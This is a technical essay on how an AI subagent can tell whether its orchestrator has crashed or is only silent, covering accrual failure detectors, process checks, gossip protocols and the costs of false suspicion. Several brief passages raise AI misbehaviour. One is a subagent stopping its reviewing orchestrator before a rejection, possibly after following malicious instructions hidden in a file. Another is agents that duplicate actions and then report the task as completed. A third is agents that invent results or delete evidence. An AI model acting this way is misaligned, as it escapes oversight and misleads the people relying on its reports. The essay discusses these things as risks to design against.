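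A larger sampling window also reduced mistakes. The researchers tried windows from 20 to 10,000 heartbeats, and the improvement seemed to level off towards the upper end.

They then compared φ with two earlier detectors that adjust their timeouts to the network. The detector by Chen, Toueg and Aguilera predicts when the next heartbeat should arrive and adds a constant safety margin. The one by Bertier, Marin and Sens makes a similar prediction but adjusts the margin based on its recent prediction errors. All three received the same recorded arrivals and used windows of 1,000 arrivals.

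The φ detector and Chen's performed about equally. φ was slightly better at settings for fast detection, and Chen's was slightly better at cautious ones. Bertier's did poorly because it reacted strongly to lost messages and large variations in delay, but its designers had intended it for local networks, which seldom lose messages. Hayashibara and colleagues warn against giving much weight to the small difference between φ and Chen's detector. They claim that a program gets the flexibility of a suspicion level without losing performance. The results support that claim for this connection, but they don't show that the level is an accurate probability.

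### Other curves and other detectors

One remedy is to count missing heartbeats when the silence is long. In *Flexible Failure Detection with κ-FD*, Hayashibara, Défago and Katayama (2004) proposed a detector in which each expected heartbeat contributes a value between 0, when it isn't due yet, and 1, when the detector considers it lost. The suspicion level κ is the sum of these values. According to Défago and colleagues, the detector works this way because lost messages and variations in delay usually have different causes, so one distribution cannot describe both well.

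Suppose a heartbeat in the running example counts as lost 4 seconds after it was due. At the end of the 90-second call, κ is 8 because eight heartbeats count as lost. This is much easier to interpret than 349. But κ still can't distinguish a blocked loop from a crash, and a threshold of 10 missed heartbeats is equivalent to a timeout of 104 seconds.

Other designers replaced the bell curve. Several of their detectors also skip the logarithm and report the estimated share of gaps that are shorter than the present silence, a number between 0 and 1. A level of 0.9 corresponds to a φ of 1 and a level of 0.99 to a φ of 2, so the results can still be compared:

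- **An exponential curve** has a much heavier tail and needs only the mean. In the running example its level at 90 seconds corresponds to a φ of 3.9 instead of 349. On the other hand, a threshold equivalent to a φ of 8 then takes 184 seconds to reach, so the subagent would notice a real crash about three minutes late.
- **A Weibull curve** has an adjustable shape. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *A Weibull distribution accrual failure detector for cloud computing*, report that it was faster and more accurate than other detectors on unstable networks.
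- **A histogram** of past gaps assumes no particular shape. If one stored gap in a hundred lasts 90 seconds, it correctly gives a level of 0.99 just before that point, equivalent to a φ of 2. But once a silence exceeds every gap in the window, the estimated probability of a later heartbeat is zero.

In a simulation in *Dynamic IoT Choreographies* (2018), the histogram detected failures faster than φ but made many more mistakes, because it had too few stored gaps to form a smooth curve. The simulation drew its heartbeat times from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 9. More than a third of such values are negative, so the simulation is a poor guide to real gaps.

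*Low-Overhead Accrual Failure Detector* (Ren, Dong and colleagues, 2012) went further and dropped both the distribution and the sampling window to save memory and power on mobile devices.

The broadest comparison is the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, who ran 13 detectors on computers in Sweden, Poland and Belgium with 10 or 100 heartbeats a second. For each scenario, they set a limit on detection time and looked for the detector that made the fewest false suspicions or was wrong for the smallest share of the time. No detector won in every case. Of the 78 combinations with a winner, φ won five and the exponential version won six, all with detection-time limits of 100 or 200 milliseconds. The Weibull and histogram versions won none.

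When the limit was half a second or more, accrual detectors never came first. The detector that came first most often was 2W, which calculates a timeout from two windows of heartbeats. In the benchmark, one window held the last 1,000 heartbeats, to record stable periods, and the other held only the latest, to react to sudden changes. This suggests that a subagent able to wait for many heartbeat intervals might do better with a good adaptive timeout than with φ. But the benchmark measured network delays, and an orchestrator that stops for tool calls may behave quite differently.

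In one of its recordings, the average gap was about 10 milliseconds and 99.9% of gaps were under 68 milliseconds, but a single gap lasted 219.7 seconds. With the mean and standard deviation of the whole recording, including that gap, φ would have reached about 5.5 million, although the sender had not crashed. The gap added only one false suspicion to the count, but it noticeably increased the share of time the detectors were wrong. A subagent that waits hours for an orchestrator paused on a human approval would likewise make a single mistake that lasts most of the day.

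### Settings in Akka, Hazelcast and Cassandra

Three widely used systems include versions of the detector, and their developers have added settings to deal with gaps that the formula handles badly.

Akka, a toolkit for building distributed programs, follows the 2004 formula with two corrections, listed in its *PhiAccrualFailureDetector* documentation. A minimum standard deviation keeps very regular heartbeats from making the detector too sensitive to small delays. An "acceptable heartbeat pause" allows for occasional longer interruptions, such as when a program stops to free memory. Akka's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* guide shows how a 3-second pause affects the curve, but it wrongly describes φ as the likelihood that a machine is down.

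In the running example, a pause of 80 seconds would solve the long tool call problem. If the detector adds the pause to the mean, φ is only 0.3 at 90 seconds and takes about 101 seconds to reach a threshold of 8. But the designer has to know about the 90-second calls in advance, and the pause accounts for most of the waiting time.

An Akka developer made much the same complaint in a 2013 ticket on the project site Assembla, *Replace the PhiAccrualDetector with a simple timeout detector*. Measurements had shown that heartbeat delays did not generally follow a normal distribution, and the team's advice to users was mostly to change the acceptable pause. The developer also argued that people care how long a system takes to respond, not whether it is 99.66% likely to be up. Another developer largely agreed but thought that some users might want a pause of zero, to detect failures quickly even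 if that meant more mistakes. The team kept the default because users could plug in their own detector.

Hazelcast, a platform that keeps data in the memory of several machines, offers the φ detector as an option, with a default threshold of 10 and a default window of 200 samples. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* page repeats the 2004 interpretation, in which a threshold of 1 means about 10% mistakes, 2 means 1% and so on. At one heartbeat a second, a threshold of 10 would then mean about one false suspicion per machine every 300 years. Few users need that much caution, so the high default makes more sense as an allowance for delays that the bell curve doesn't predict. The example configuration also contains a plain timeout of 60 seconds.

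The Cassandra database uses the exponential curve, which reduces the calculation to a division. According to a comment in Apache Cassandra's issue tracker, the score is the time since the last heartbeat divided by the average of the last 1,000 intervals. The source code, as reposted by Tencent Cloud, multiplies this by 0.434, which is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. According to a code comment, this factor is useful only for compatibility, because users were used to a default threshold of 8.

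A threshold of 8 therefore means a silence of about 18 average intervals, and 10 means about 23. Cloud users were raising the threshold to 10 because the detector kept marking working machines as down, but the ticket *Expose setting of phi in the FailureDetector* called it "dangerous" to offer the setting to everyone, since the difference between 8 and 10 was hard to explain. AxonOps' *nodetool failuredetector* guide now suggests 12 for networks with long delays.

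Keeping long tool calls out of the sampling window would risk false alarms like those once seen in Apache Cassandra, which at one time ignored heartbeat intervals above a set limit. A user reported that with a low limit, such as 200 milliseconds, Cassandra ignored nearly all intervals, because heartbeat information normally took up to 3 seconds to spread. The average was then far too short, and Cassandra kept marking working machines as down and then up again. The user's team replaced the detector with a fixed timeout. A harness that discarded the 90-second gap as an outlier would similarly get a φ of 349 at the next long call.

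A new detector also needs time to collect samples. According to another report to Apache Cassandra, newly discovered machines are falsely suspected because the detector's window is nearly empty, and useful statistics require at least 30 samples. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, a subagent would need five minutes to collect 30 samples and almost three hours to fill a window of 1,000, and it may finish its task before then. Akka starts with an estimated interval and a deliberately large standard deviation. A harness could do better by keeping one record of samples for each orchestrator and giving it to every new subagent.

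Somebody still has to choose the threshold. *BALLAST* (2025) proposes learning the timeout instead, for systems in which several machines elect a leader and replace it when it seems to have failed. It uses a contextual bandit, a simple form of machine learning that chooses among a few options and favours those that have worked well in similar conditions. Each election provides feedback, and the aim is to minimise the time during which the system cannot accept new data. A subagent gets much less feedback, because it may face only one long silence while it runs. If it exits before the orchestrator replies, it never finds out whether its suspicion was correct.

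## Evidence other than missing heartbeats

The impossibility proofs apply to a subagent that can observe only its own clock and the messages it receives. A real subagent may have more evidence. The operating system keeps a list of running processes, a supervisor program can detect when a process it started has ended, and a network switch can detect whether a machine is still sending anything. *A new approach to detecting failures in distributed systems* uses the term "inside information" for such evidence from the component that may have failed. Some of it can prove a crash, which silence alone cannot do in an asynchronous system. But it depends on its own assumptions, and much of it is unavailable to the subagent when the orchestrator runs on another machine.

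### The process table and the closed connection

*Detecting failures in distributed systems with the FALCON spy network* (Leners, Wu and colleagues, 2011) describes Falcon, a failure detector for data centres. When a monitor suspects that an application on the same machine has crashed, its final check is to look for the application's entry in the operating system's process table. If the entry is missing, the process no longer exists.

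The subagent waiting for permission to merge could run the same check if it shares a machine with its orchestrator. In *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, Gopinathan suggests commands such as `ps | grep claude`, which searches the list of processes for the word "claude". That search can match any Claude process, perhaps even the subagent's own, and so make a dead orchestrator look alive. The subagent needs both the orchestrator's process number and its start time, because operating systems eventually reuse process numbers. A subagent inside a container, a closed-off environment on a shared machine, normally sees only the processes in that container, so not finding the orchestrator there doesn't prove that it crashed.

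Unix-like systems offer a simpler test if the orchestrator's process started the subagent's process directly. When a parent process dies, the system assigns its children a new parent. So if a subagent finds that its parent process ID has changed, the process that started it has ended.

Finding the orchestrator in the process table proves much less than not finding it. Gopinathan concedes in a footnote that a listed process may be stuck in an endless tool call, or that the agent may have stopped working on the task. Even a dead process can stay in the table, labelled "defunct", until its parent collects its exit status.

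A closed connection is weaker evidence of a crash. When a process ends, the operating system closes its connections, and a program at the other end usually detects this almost at once. But a working harness or a server between the two agents may also close an idle connection. In Falcon, the monitor treats a closed channel to the application only as grounds for suspicion, and then checks the process table. An open connection doesn't prove that the orchestrator is still running, either. A machine that loses power sends no closing message, so the subagent's side of the connection may look open for a long time.

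### Notices from a broker or a supervisor

Some agents exchange messages through a broker, a server that passes them on. Brokers that use MQTT, a protocol common in smart homes, let each program leave a message called a Last Will and Testament when it connects. If the connection ends without the program signing off, the broker sends that message to all subscribers. *HearthNet* uses this feature alongside heartbeats to announce unexpected disconnections.

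A last will proves only that the broker lost its connection to the orchestrator. The broker may have seen the connection close, which often happens right after a crash. Or it may have received nothing for one and a half times the keep-alive period the orchestrator agreed to when it connected. In that case the last will results from a timeout, and an orchestrator with a bad wireless connection can trigger it while still running.

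The broker can also fail together with the agent it reports on. In HearthNet's test system, the broker ran on the same Mac mini as the root agent. If only the root agent's process crashed, the broker could still announce the crash. If the computer lost power, the managers would receive no last will and would only lose their connection to the broker, which would also happen in a network fault.

A supervisor has better evidence than missing heartbeats because it starts the orchestrator's process, and the operating system notifies it when that process ends. The operating system also supplies an exit status, which helps to distinguish a crash from a normal exit. A subagent on another machine can't read the process table directly, so a supervisor's report is usually the closest substitute. The subagent has to trust the supervisor, and the report has to reach it. If the supervisor runs on the same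 machine as the orchestrator, it will also stop reporting when that machine fails.

Falcon deals with this last problem by stacking its monitors, which Leners and colleagues call spies. The application, the operating system, the software that runs virtual machines, and the network switch each have one. Each spy also detects the failure of the one above it. If the operating system crashes and takes the application's spy with it, the spy in the virtual-machine layer can still report the crash.

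These spies also use timeouts, but on local events that are much more regular than messages across a network. To check the operating system, for example, a high-priority process adds one to a counter every millisecond, and the layer below checks every 100 milliseconds that the counter has risen. Leners and colleagues deliberately overloaded the system for half an hour. In all 18,000 checks, the counter had risen by at least 34, and a rise of one would have been enough to pass. An orchestrator's model calls are far less regular, so a timeout on its main loop would have much less margin.

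Nothing monitors the switch at the bottom of the stack. If the switch doesn't answer, Falcon cannot tell a slow network from a broken one, so it waits until the connection returns. The original uncertainty remains, but it is now about the network rather than the orchestrator's program.

### Asking other agents to try

A subagent with siblings can ask them to contact the orchestrator. Das, Gupta and Motivala (2002), in *SWIM*, describe a protocol that does this for large groups of processes. In each period, every member works through these steps:

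1. It sends a ping to one other member and waits a short time for a reply.
2. If none arrives, it asks k other members, chosen at random, to ping the same target and pass back any reply.
3. If it still has no reply by the end of the period, it tells the group that it suspects the target.
4. Any member that reaches the target later can announce that it is alive, and so can the target itself. If nobody does so before a further timeout expires, the group declares the target faulty and drops it.

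The indirect pings avoid network problems on the path between two particular members. Suppose each packet has a 90% chance of arriving, independently of the others. A direct ping and its reply both arrive 81% of the time, so 19% of direct attempts fail. An indirect attempt takes four packets and succeeds about 66% of the time. The chance that the direct attempt and all indirect attempts fail is about 6.5% with one helper and under 1% with three.

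The calculation no longer works if the failures have a common cause, such as a long tool call that blocks every ping. Indirect pings help rule out a bad connection between one subagent and the orchestrator, but they cannot distinguish a crashed orchestrator from a busy one.

If a sibling subagent passes on a reply from the orchestrator, that reply is no stronger evidence than a direct one. A helper program may have sent the reply while the orchestrator's main loop was stuck.

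In SWIM, every announcement about a member carries an "incarnation number" so that old announcements don't override newer ones. Only the member itself can raise its number, which it does to refute a suspicion it has learned about. An "alive" message with a higher number overrides an earlier suspicion, but a declaration that a member is faulty overrides everything, whatever the number. If an orchestrator spent an hour waiting for a person's approval without answering pings, its own subagents could therefore remove it from the group before it resumed.

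Das and colleagues tested whether it helps to suspect a process before declaring it failed. They deliberately dropped 10% of all packets while 17 processes tried to join a group one after another. The group settled at 12 members with the suspicion step, but at 2 and 4 in the two versions without it, because members kept expelling others that were working. They say that suspicion reduces false detections but doesn't eliminate them, and five of the 17 processes were still missing from the largest group. They add that more aggressive settings for the number of helpers and the suspicion timeout would have made all three versions more robust.

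A slow process, such as one that is losing many packets, may wrongly report several healthy ones as failed. A subagent that cannot reach its orchestrator should therefore check whether it can reach any other process. If its siblings don't answer either, the fault may well be in its own connection.

### Unreachable, crashed and stalled

The Agent Status Protocol, which Gosmar and colleagues proposed in October 2026, would collect much of this evidence on one server. The server would accept observations from supervisors and other agents as well as heartbeats.

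In the protocol, only the server may infer from silence that an orchestrator is "unreachable". A supervisor or adapter reports that it has "crashed". Either state overrides the orchestrator's last report about itself until the orchestrator sends something new. Reports about the orchestrator from other programs don't count as its heartbeats, so a subagent that keeps reporting problems with its orchestrator cannot keep it listed as running.

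A third state, "stalled", covers an orchestrator that is alive but making no progress. Heartbeats from a separate thread cannot reveal this by themselves, because they continue even if the main loop has hung. The proposal therefore recommends sending heartbeats from the main loop and adding a progress counter. A loop that stops during the 90-second test suite will still look unreachable, but one that keeps running while it waits will keep sending heartbeats. These can carry the activity code "tool-call", while the counter stays at, say, 1742 until the tests finish and then rises to 1743.

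A heartbeat from the main loop shows that the loop is running, and a rising counter shows that it is completing steps. An agent can declare how long the counter may go without rising. If it declares five minutes and its tests hang, the server marks the agent as stalled after the counter has not risen for five minutes. The server applies this limit only while the agent has a task listed as working or retrying, so a task waiting for approval, information or another agent does not trigger it.

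The declared time is a timeout like any other. Zhu and colleagues found that one tool call in a hundred lasted longer than 3.6 minutes, so a three-minute limit would label some working orchestrators as stalled. The proposal advises setting the limit separately for each agent and, where useful, for each type of task. The counter rises after every model call, whether or not the call was useful, so an orchestrator that keeps repeating the same failed search will appear to be making progress.

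For the subagent with a change to merge, the entries on a status server might mean the following.

| Entry for the orchestrator | Likely meaning for the subagent |
|---|---|
| Busy, with a rising counter | The orchestrator is working, though not necessarily on this task |
| Task awaiting approval | A person has to answer before the orchestrator continues |
| Rate-limited | The orchestrator is running but the model provider is temporarily refusing its requests |
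| Stalled | The loop is turning, but no step has finished for longer than expected |
| Unreachable | A crash, a blocked loop or a broken connection |
| Crashed | A supervisor or adapter has detected an abnormal end |
| Offline | The orchestrator signed off, or the server gave up after a long silence, 24 hours by default advice |

The last state an orchestrator reported before going silent is also useful evidence. Agents report each change of state as it happens, and the server keeps displaying the last known task state, labeled as stale. A blocked loop is a more plausible explanation for the silence if the orchestrator last reported "awaiting approval" than if it was writing a file. This is still a guess, because the orchestrator might have crashed while waiting.

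The server can also send a single probe to an agent that has missed its deadline, if the agent has supplied a probe address. Gosmar and colleagues interpret an answer as a sign that the reporting path is faulty and the agent is not. That is doubtful for agents that follow the same paper's advice about heartbeats. If the main loop sends the heartbeats and a separate thread answers probes, a blocked loop will also stop the heartbeats while probes are still answered.

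A status server can be wrong. It can lose contact with an orchestrator that the subagent can still reach, in which case a fresh message from the orchestrator is better evidence than the server's report of "unreachable". The proposal also allows developers to build the server's functions into an existing component, such as the orchestrator. That would suit a system in which the orchestrator monitors all the other agents, but it wouldn't help a subagent detect an orchestrator crash, because the crash would also take down the status server.

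### Partial failures

A "gray failure" is a fault that leaves a component partly working, so that it may look healthy to its monitor but broken to the programs that depend on it. An orchestrator could fail this way if it answered every ping but its messages to one subagent were lost, or if it lost track of that subagent when its harness condensed a long conversation.

Common health checks don't cover such cases well. *Towards an Agent Operating System* points out that the checks cloud platforms use to restart unresponsive programs give only a yes or a no. Gosmar and colleagues argue that an agent can be alive and ready while its task is legitimately waiting for a person, or that its process can be healthy while its budget is exhausted. Their protocol therefore records an agent's life cycle, health and tasks separately, along with its turn to speak in a group conversation and any restrictions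 set by an operator.

The process table can still show whether a particular process has ended, but not whether a confirmation is still on its way, which depends on the orchestrator's memory, its budget and the people it is waiting for. A subagent may be worse off with a live orchestrator that has forgotten it than with a crashed one, because no supervisor will report anything wrong.

More detailed reports help only if they are accurate, and agents can invent results or delete evidence. *Towards an Agent Operating System* therefore recommends records that the agent cannot alter and checks for unusual patterns in its behaviour. The Agent Status Protocol similarly displays other agents' observations next to the agent's own report. A subagent whose calls to the orchestrator keep timing out could report this, and observers would see the complaint beside the orchestrator's own report of "healthy".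 The complaint would not change the official health state, and Gosmar and colleagues leave open whether several independent complaints should change it.

### Stopping the suspect

A detector can make its suspicion true by stopping the process it suspects, as the Isis toolkit does. Chandra and Toueg warn that too many premature timeouts could then shut down the whole system. They also cite a proof that being able to stop processes is not enough to solve the group membership problem, where processes must agree on which of them are still members, in an asynchronous system.

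Falcon is more selective and tries to kill only the smallest part needed to be sure the application is down. If the application's spy suspects a crash but still finds the process in the process table, it has the operating system kill it. The spy then checks the table every 5 milliseconds and reports the application as down only once the entry is gone. If the process won't die, Falcon kills a lower layer, such as the whole virtual machine, after a long timeout.

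In tests with a range of failures, Falcon detected 99% of them within several hundred milliseconds. Existing detectors took ten to a hundred times as long. Programs that rely on Falcon are simpler because they don't need code to handle false reports of a crash. But Falcon sometimes kills a process that would have recovered.

Falcon could be risky to use on an orchestrator. Its application spy calls a function that checks whether the program is doing its job, and developers have to write this function for each program. For a web service, it might test whether the main loop has handled a request recently. For an orchestrator, the developer would have to decide how long a model call may last before the function returns "down". If the limit is too short, Falcon will kill a working orchestrator in the middle of its job.

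If anyone is to have the power to kill the orchestrator, it should be a supervisor of both agents, partly for a technical reason. Falcon places the component that kills a program one layer below that program, where it can stop the program and confirm that it has stopped. A subagent on another machine can do neither. If it sent a stop command and heard nothing back, it would be as uncertain as before.

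A subagent also sees too little of the situation to decide whether to stop its orchestrator. The orchestrator may be silent because it is busy with five other subagents, and stopping it over one missing reply would leave them all without an orchestrator. If both agents could stop each other, a network fault could lead each to suspect and stop the other.

The most serious objection to letting a subagent stop its orchestrator is that this gives the subagent authority over its reviewer. In the running example, the orchestrator reviews the subagent's change, and a subagent that could stop it might do so just before a rejection, either by mistake or because it had followed malicious instructions hidden in a file. The subagent can safely report its suspicion to a supervisor, which can check the process table and decide whether to stop the orchestrator. Even a justified kill would not give the subagent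 permission to merge. It would only establish that this orchestrator process will not send any more messages, although one it sent earlier could still arrive.

### When a crashed orchestrator comes back

Proof of a crash applies only to the process that crashed, and the orchestrator may restart as a new process. Falcon gives each instance of a program a generation number. After a restart, it still reports the old instance as down and treats the new one as a different target, because the program may have lost part of its memory in the crash.

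If the new process loads the saved conversation, it has the same task, plan and authority to approve the merge, so for the subagent's purposes it may still be the same orchestrator. A subagent that has correctly detected the crash should therefore not conclude that nobody will ever answer.

But the saved conversation may be out of date. Suppose the orchestrator last saved its state at 12:00, the subagent reported its test results at 12:01, and the orchestrator crashed at 12:02. The restarted orchestrator has no record of the report. It may wait for results that the subagent has already sent, or give the same job to a new subagent, so that two agents try to merge the same change. After a restart, the subagent should resend its report, labeled as a repeat.

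HearthNet uses a more thorough method, in which a "librarian" agent on a separate computer keeps a shared record of tasks and results in Git, which stores every version of a set of files. A restarted agent first reads the latest version. Its commands can name the version they are based on, and any command that changes a device also needs a short-lived lease from the root agent.

Zhan and colleagues tested this in their HearthNet system by restarting a manager agent, which then tried to repeat a command from before its crash. The root agent rejected the command because the record had changed in the meantime. In the reported trials, the system rejected all five stale commands and all five expired or invalid leases, with no false rejections. These are small numbers from a single home with four agents, but the check is a simple comparison that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. For a merge,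 the orchestrator could similarly tie its approval to a particular version of the main branch, and the subagent would ask again if the branch had changed.

OpenClaw, the software that runs HearthNet's agents, also restores subagents after a crash. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, recently interrupted subagents resume automatically from their saved transcripts when the Gateway, the program they run inside, restarts. This works even if the Gateway crashed too suddenly to record the interruption, as long as the saved session identifies the exact subagent that was running and no newer run has taken over. The resumed subagent keeps its original task and its link to the session that requested it, which OpenClaw also tries to notify.

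To prevent endless cycles of crashing and restarting, OpenClaw marks a subagent's session and stops resuming it automatically if the subagent needs recovery repeatedly within a short time. It also stops counting an unfinished run as active after two hours, or after the run's own time limit plus a short grace period if that is longer. According to the documentation, a missing end time is not permanent proof that a subagent is still alive. It would be sensible for a subagent, likewise, not to treat the lack of a recorded crash as permanent proof that its orchestrator is alive.

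Subagents share the Gateway's process, so a Gateway crash stops them along with any orchestrator running there, and no subagent can notice that the orchestrator has stopped responding. When a subagent resumes, its transcript may show no obvious gap, even if hours have passed and its test results are out of date. The harness should tell it that it was interrupted and for how long.

OpenClaw cancels an orchestrator's subagents if a person explicitly stops the orchestrator's run, but lets them continue if the run finishes or times out by itself. When a subagent stops receiving messages, its orchestrator's run may therefore have ended without a crash, and the orchestrator's session may still be able to receive the result later. OpenClaw stores accepted results in a database that survives restarts, so the orchestrator doesn't have to be active when the subagent finishes.

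### Who can monitor whom

Most of the monitoring in these agent systems is of subagents by their orchestrators. HearthNet's root agent watches its managers' heartbeats, and when a manager fails, it checks the shared record to see which tasks are complete, in progress or blocked. It reissues an unfinished task only if another live manager can do it and the current rules still allow it. Zhan and colleagues describe no equivalent procedure for managers that lose the root agent. All the agents use the same broker, so a manager could presumably subscribe to the root agent's heartbeats or last will, but someone would have to design its response.

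OpenClaw's documentation explains how to list, recover and stop subagents, but not how a subagent can check on its parent session. The subagent tools in OpenAI's Agents API are also for managing subagents, not for checking on the orchestrator. In Claude Code, the orchestrator receives a notice when a provider error ends a background subagent, but Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe a similar notice to subagents when an error ends the orchestrator.

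The Agent Status Protocol would let an orchestrator and a subagent monitor each other. The proposal requires a subagent to have permission to read the server, because a list of which systems are running and failing is useful to attackers. An operator could let a subagent read only its own orchestrator's entry. The protocol is still a draft, and Gosmar and colleagues list a reference implementation and independent trials as future work.

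Gopinathan suggests a tool that lets agents check whether others are alive, which would be easy to add to existing harnesses. If the orchestrator is on the same machine, the tool could look up the orchestrator's process number. If it is elsewhere, the tool could query the supervisor and return the time of the last confirmed activity, the source of the information and whether a restart is under way. The tool should also be able to return "unknown", so that a failed lookup isn't reported as a crash.

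Even without such a tool, HearthNet stops managers from operating devices soon after the root agent crashes. Managers need a lease to operate a device, and only the root agent can issue one. If the root agent disappears, its existing leases soon expire and the devices reject further commands, whether or not any manager has noticed the crash.

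## Weighing false suspicion against missed detection

Even if a subagent's errors can only delay its work, delays matter, and a designer choosing a timeout needs numbers. The guarantees that define Chandra and Toueg's detector classes don't provide any. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000) point out in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* that a detector that takes an hour to suspect a crashed process can still be used to solve consensus in an asynchronous system, but is useless to a program that has to reach consensus many times a minute.

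### Measuring speed and accuracy

Chen and colleagues proposed several measures of how well a detector works. Three of them matter most here:

- **Detection time:** the time from a crash until the detector starts suspecting the crashed process for good.
- **Mistake rate:** how often, on average, the detector starts suspecting a process that is still running.
- **Mistake duration:** how long a false suspicion lasts before the detector withdraws it.

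Comparing failure detectors requires both the mistake rate and the mistake duration. Suppose one detector repeatedly trusts a running orchestrator for 12 minutes and then suspects it for 4, while another trusts it for 3 minutes and suspects it for 1. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes, which is much worse for a subagent that exits at every suspicion. A third detector that alternates between 8 minutes of trust and 8 of suspicion makes mistakes as often as the first, but it is right only half the time. A subagent that pauses whenever it suspects a crash would lose twice as much time with the third detector as with the first.

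A longer timeout delays the detection of every crash, but it can reduce false suspicions, because some gaps between heartbeats exceed only the shorter timeout. The size of the reduction depends on how the gap lengths are distributed. The table uses the running example, in which heartbeats arrive every 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The last two columns describe an orchestrator that is just as regular except that one gap in a hundred lasts 90 seconds because of a long tool call.

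| Timeout | Average detection time | False suspicions, regular gaps | False suspicions, some long calls | Average mistake duration, some long calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds | 11 seconds | 12 a day | 91 a day | 65 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 15 seconds | One in 13 months | 80 a day | 70 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 55 seconds | Practically none | 80 a day | 30 seconds |
| 100 seconds | 95 seconds | Practically none | Practically none | – |

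(The average detection time is about 5 seconds shorter than the timeout because a crash usually happens partway between two heartbeats.)

When the orchestrator's messages arrive at regular intervals, raising the timeout from 16 to 20 seconds almost eliminates false suspicions. If some calls delay those messages by more than a minute, raising the timeout from 20 to 60 seconds makes each false suspicion shorter but doesn't prevent any, and it delays detection of a real crash by 40 seconds. Preventing these false suspicions requires a timeout longer than the call.

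Chen and colleagues also show how to calculate a detector's settings from a program's requirements. In their example, the detector must detect a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average, and correct its mistakes within a minute on average. The network loses 1% of messages and delays the rest by 0.02 seconds on average. Their procedure gives a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and a deadline 20.03 seconds after each heartbeat is sent.

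Each heartbeat has a deadline, when the monitoring process checks whether it has received that heartbeat or any later one. The sender should have sent two more by then, the last of them 0.09 seconds before the deadline, so a false suspicion requires all three to be lost or late. The deadlines depend on when heartbeats are sent, so this version needs synchronised clocks. An ordinary timeout starts when a heartbeat arrives, so an unusually early heartbeat leaves less time for the next one.

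The calculation assumes that heartbeats leave on schedule and that each is lost or delayed independently of the others. But a 90-second tool call in the main loop holds back several heartbeats at once. If such calls caused one gap in a hundred, the detector would make a mistake about every 18 minutes instead of once a month.

### How likely is a crash, given the silence?

These measures describe a detector's average performance, but a subagent facing a particular silence needs the probability that the orchestrator has crashed. That probability depends on how often orchestrators crash and how long they go silent while running.

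Suppose an orchestrator crashes once per 100 hours of running time on average. A hundred hours contain 36,000 heartbeat intervals, so the probability q of a crash in any one interval is about 1 in 36,000. If P_later(t) is the share of a running orchestrator's gaps that last longer than t, Bayes' rule gives:

P(crash | silence of length t) = q / (q + (1 − q) × P_later(t))

Among 36 million intervals, about 1,000 contain a crash. If the gaps follow the bell curve, about 48,600 others last longer than 16 seconds even though the orchestrator is running. After 16 seconds of silence, the probability of a crash is therefore 1,000 out of 49,600, or about 2%. Only about 10 of those others last longer than 20 seconds, so after 20 seconds the probability is 1,000 out of 1,010, or about 99%.

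Now suppose one gap in a hundred lasts over a minute. Then about 360,000 ordinary gaps last longer than 20 seconds, and the probability that the orchestrator has crashed, given 20 seconds of silence, is only about 0.3%.

| Silence | φ, regular gaps | Crash probability, regular gaps | Crash probability, one gap in a hundred over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds | 1.6 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 16 seconds | 2.9 | 2% | 0.2% |
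| 18 seconds | 4.5 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 20 seconds | 6.5 | 99% | 0.3% |

The probability in the last column hardly changes between 18 seconds and a minute, because most running orchestrators that have been silent for 18 seconds are in a long gap, where a few more seconds of silence are expected.

The suspicion level φ is not the probability of a crash because it takes no account of q. It is calculated from P_later alone, and the two are related through the odds:

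odds of a crash = q / (1 − q) × 10^φ

After 16 seconds, φ is about 2.9, which raises the odds of a crash from 1 in 36,000 to about 1 in 50. If the orchestrator crashed every 10 hours instead of every 100, the same φ would mean a 17% chance of a crash, and if it crashed every 1,000 hours, only 0.2%. Hayashibara and colleagues note that they simplified their formula by assuming crashes are rare, but a designer has to know the crash rate to turn φ into a probability.

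A subagent can't learn q from its own experience, because it will probably finish before its orchestrator ever crashes. The harness would have to record crashes over many sessions, and it should also record what orchestrators were doing before each silence. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, about 4% of tool calls lasted over a minute. If the orchestrator last reported starting a tool call, and the rate is still one crash per 100 hours, a minute of silence means only about a 0.4% chance that it has crashed. A provider outage would also change the calculation, because it would silence many running orchestrators at once.

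### What false suspicion costs

A subagent that wrongly assumes its orchestrator has crashed may abandon work that is still wanted, cause someone to repeat it, or act without authority while the orchestrator is still directing other agents. In most of the reported cases below, a person or program misjudges a subagent instead. Current products rarely let a subagent monitor its orchestrator, but misjudging either one has similar consequences.

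*We Killed Workers Mid-Thought* describes an example of abandoned work in Orchestra, a way of running several Claude Code sessions together. When a worker finished, it saved its result in a file, and a cleanup script closed the worker about 30 seconds later. Twice, a user asked a follow-up question during that time, and the script killed the worker in the middle of its answer. The script now measures the worker's processor use for three seconds first. The developers measured about 1% for an idle worker and 35% for one generating an answer. This short delay can prevent a mistake that the script couldn't undo.

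In Cursor, an AI code editor, mistaking a running subagent for a stopped one risked duplicating its work. In *Subagent is stuck immediately in Stopped state*, a user called Alan reported that new subagents were immediately labelled "Stopped" while the main agent waited for them. Cursor's staff replied that the label was usually wrong and the subagent was still running. They advised users not to interrupt, because this could start a duplicate subagent and waste tokens. Another user found that a supposedly stopped subagent was still adding files to the repository. In *Subagents false complete*, Artemonim reported a similar fault, where opening a running subagent made the main chat show it as "Completed". Staff reproduced the fault and recommended the subagent's own view as more reliable.

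Waiting was not always the right choice in Cursor either. Staff later acknowledged a separate fault in which the main agent really did wait forever, mostly for subagents running in the background. One user had already waited about 30 minutes with the same "Stopped" label showing and couldn't tell from the label alone whether to keep waiting.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate actions when they get no answer. The agents used simulated services for tasks such as charging customers, sending email and deploying software, and were told to do everything exactly once. When the service carried out a request but its reply was lost, the strongest models nearly always checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, so the models often sent it again, and both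 requests took effect in 56% of episodes. In 90% of episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent such duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. The proof compares two runs that look the same to the agent, much like the argument about a silent orchestrator. A subagent that hands its job to a new orchestrator faces the same problem, because instructions from the old one may still be on their way to other agents.

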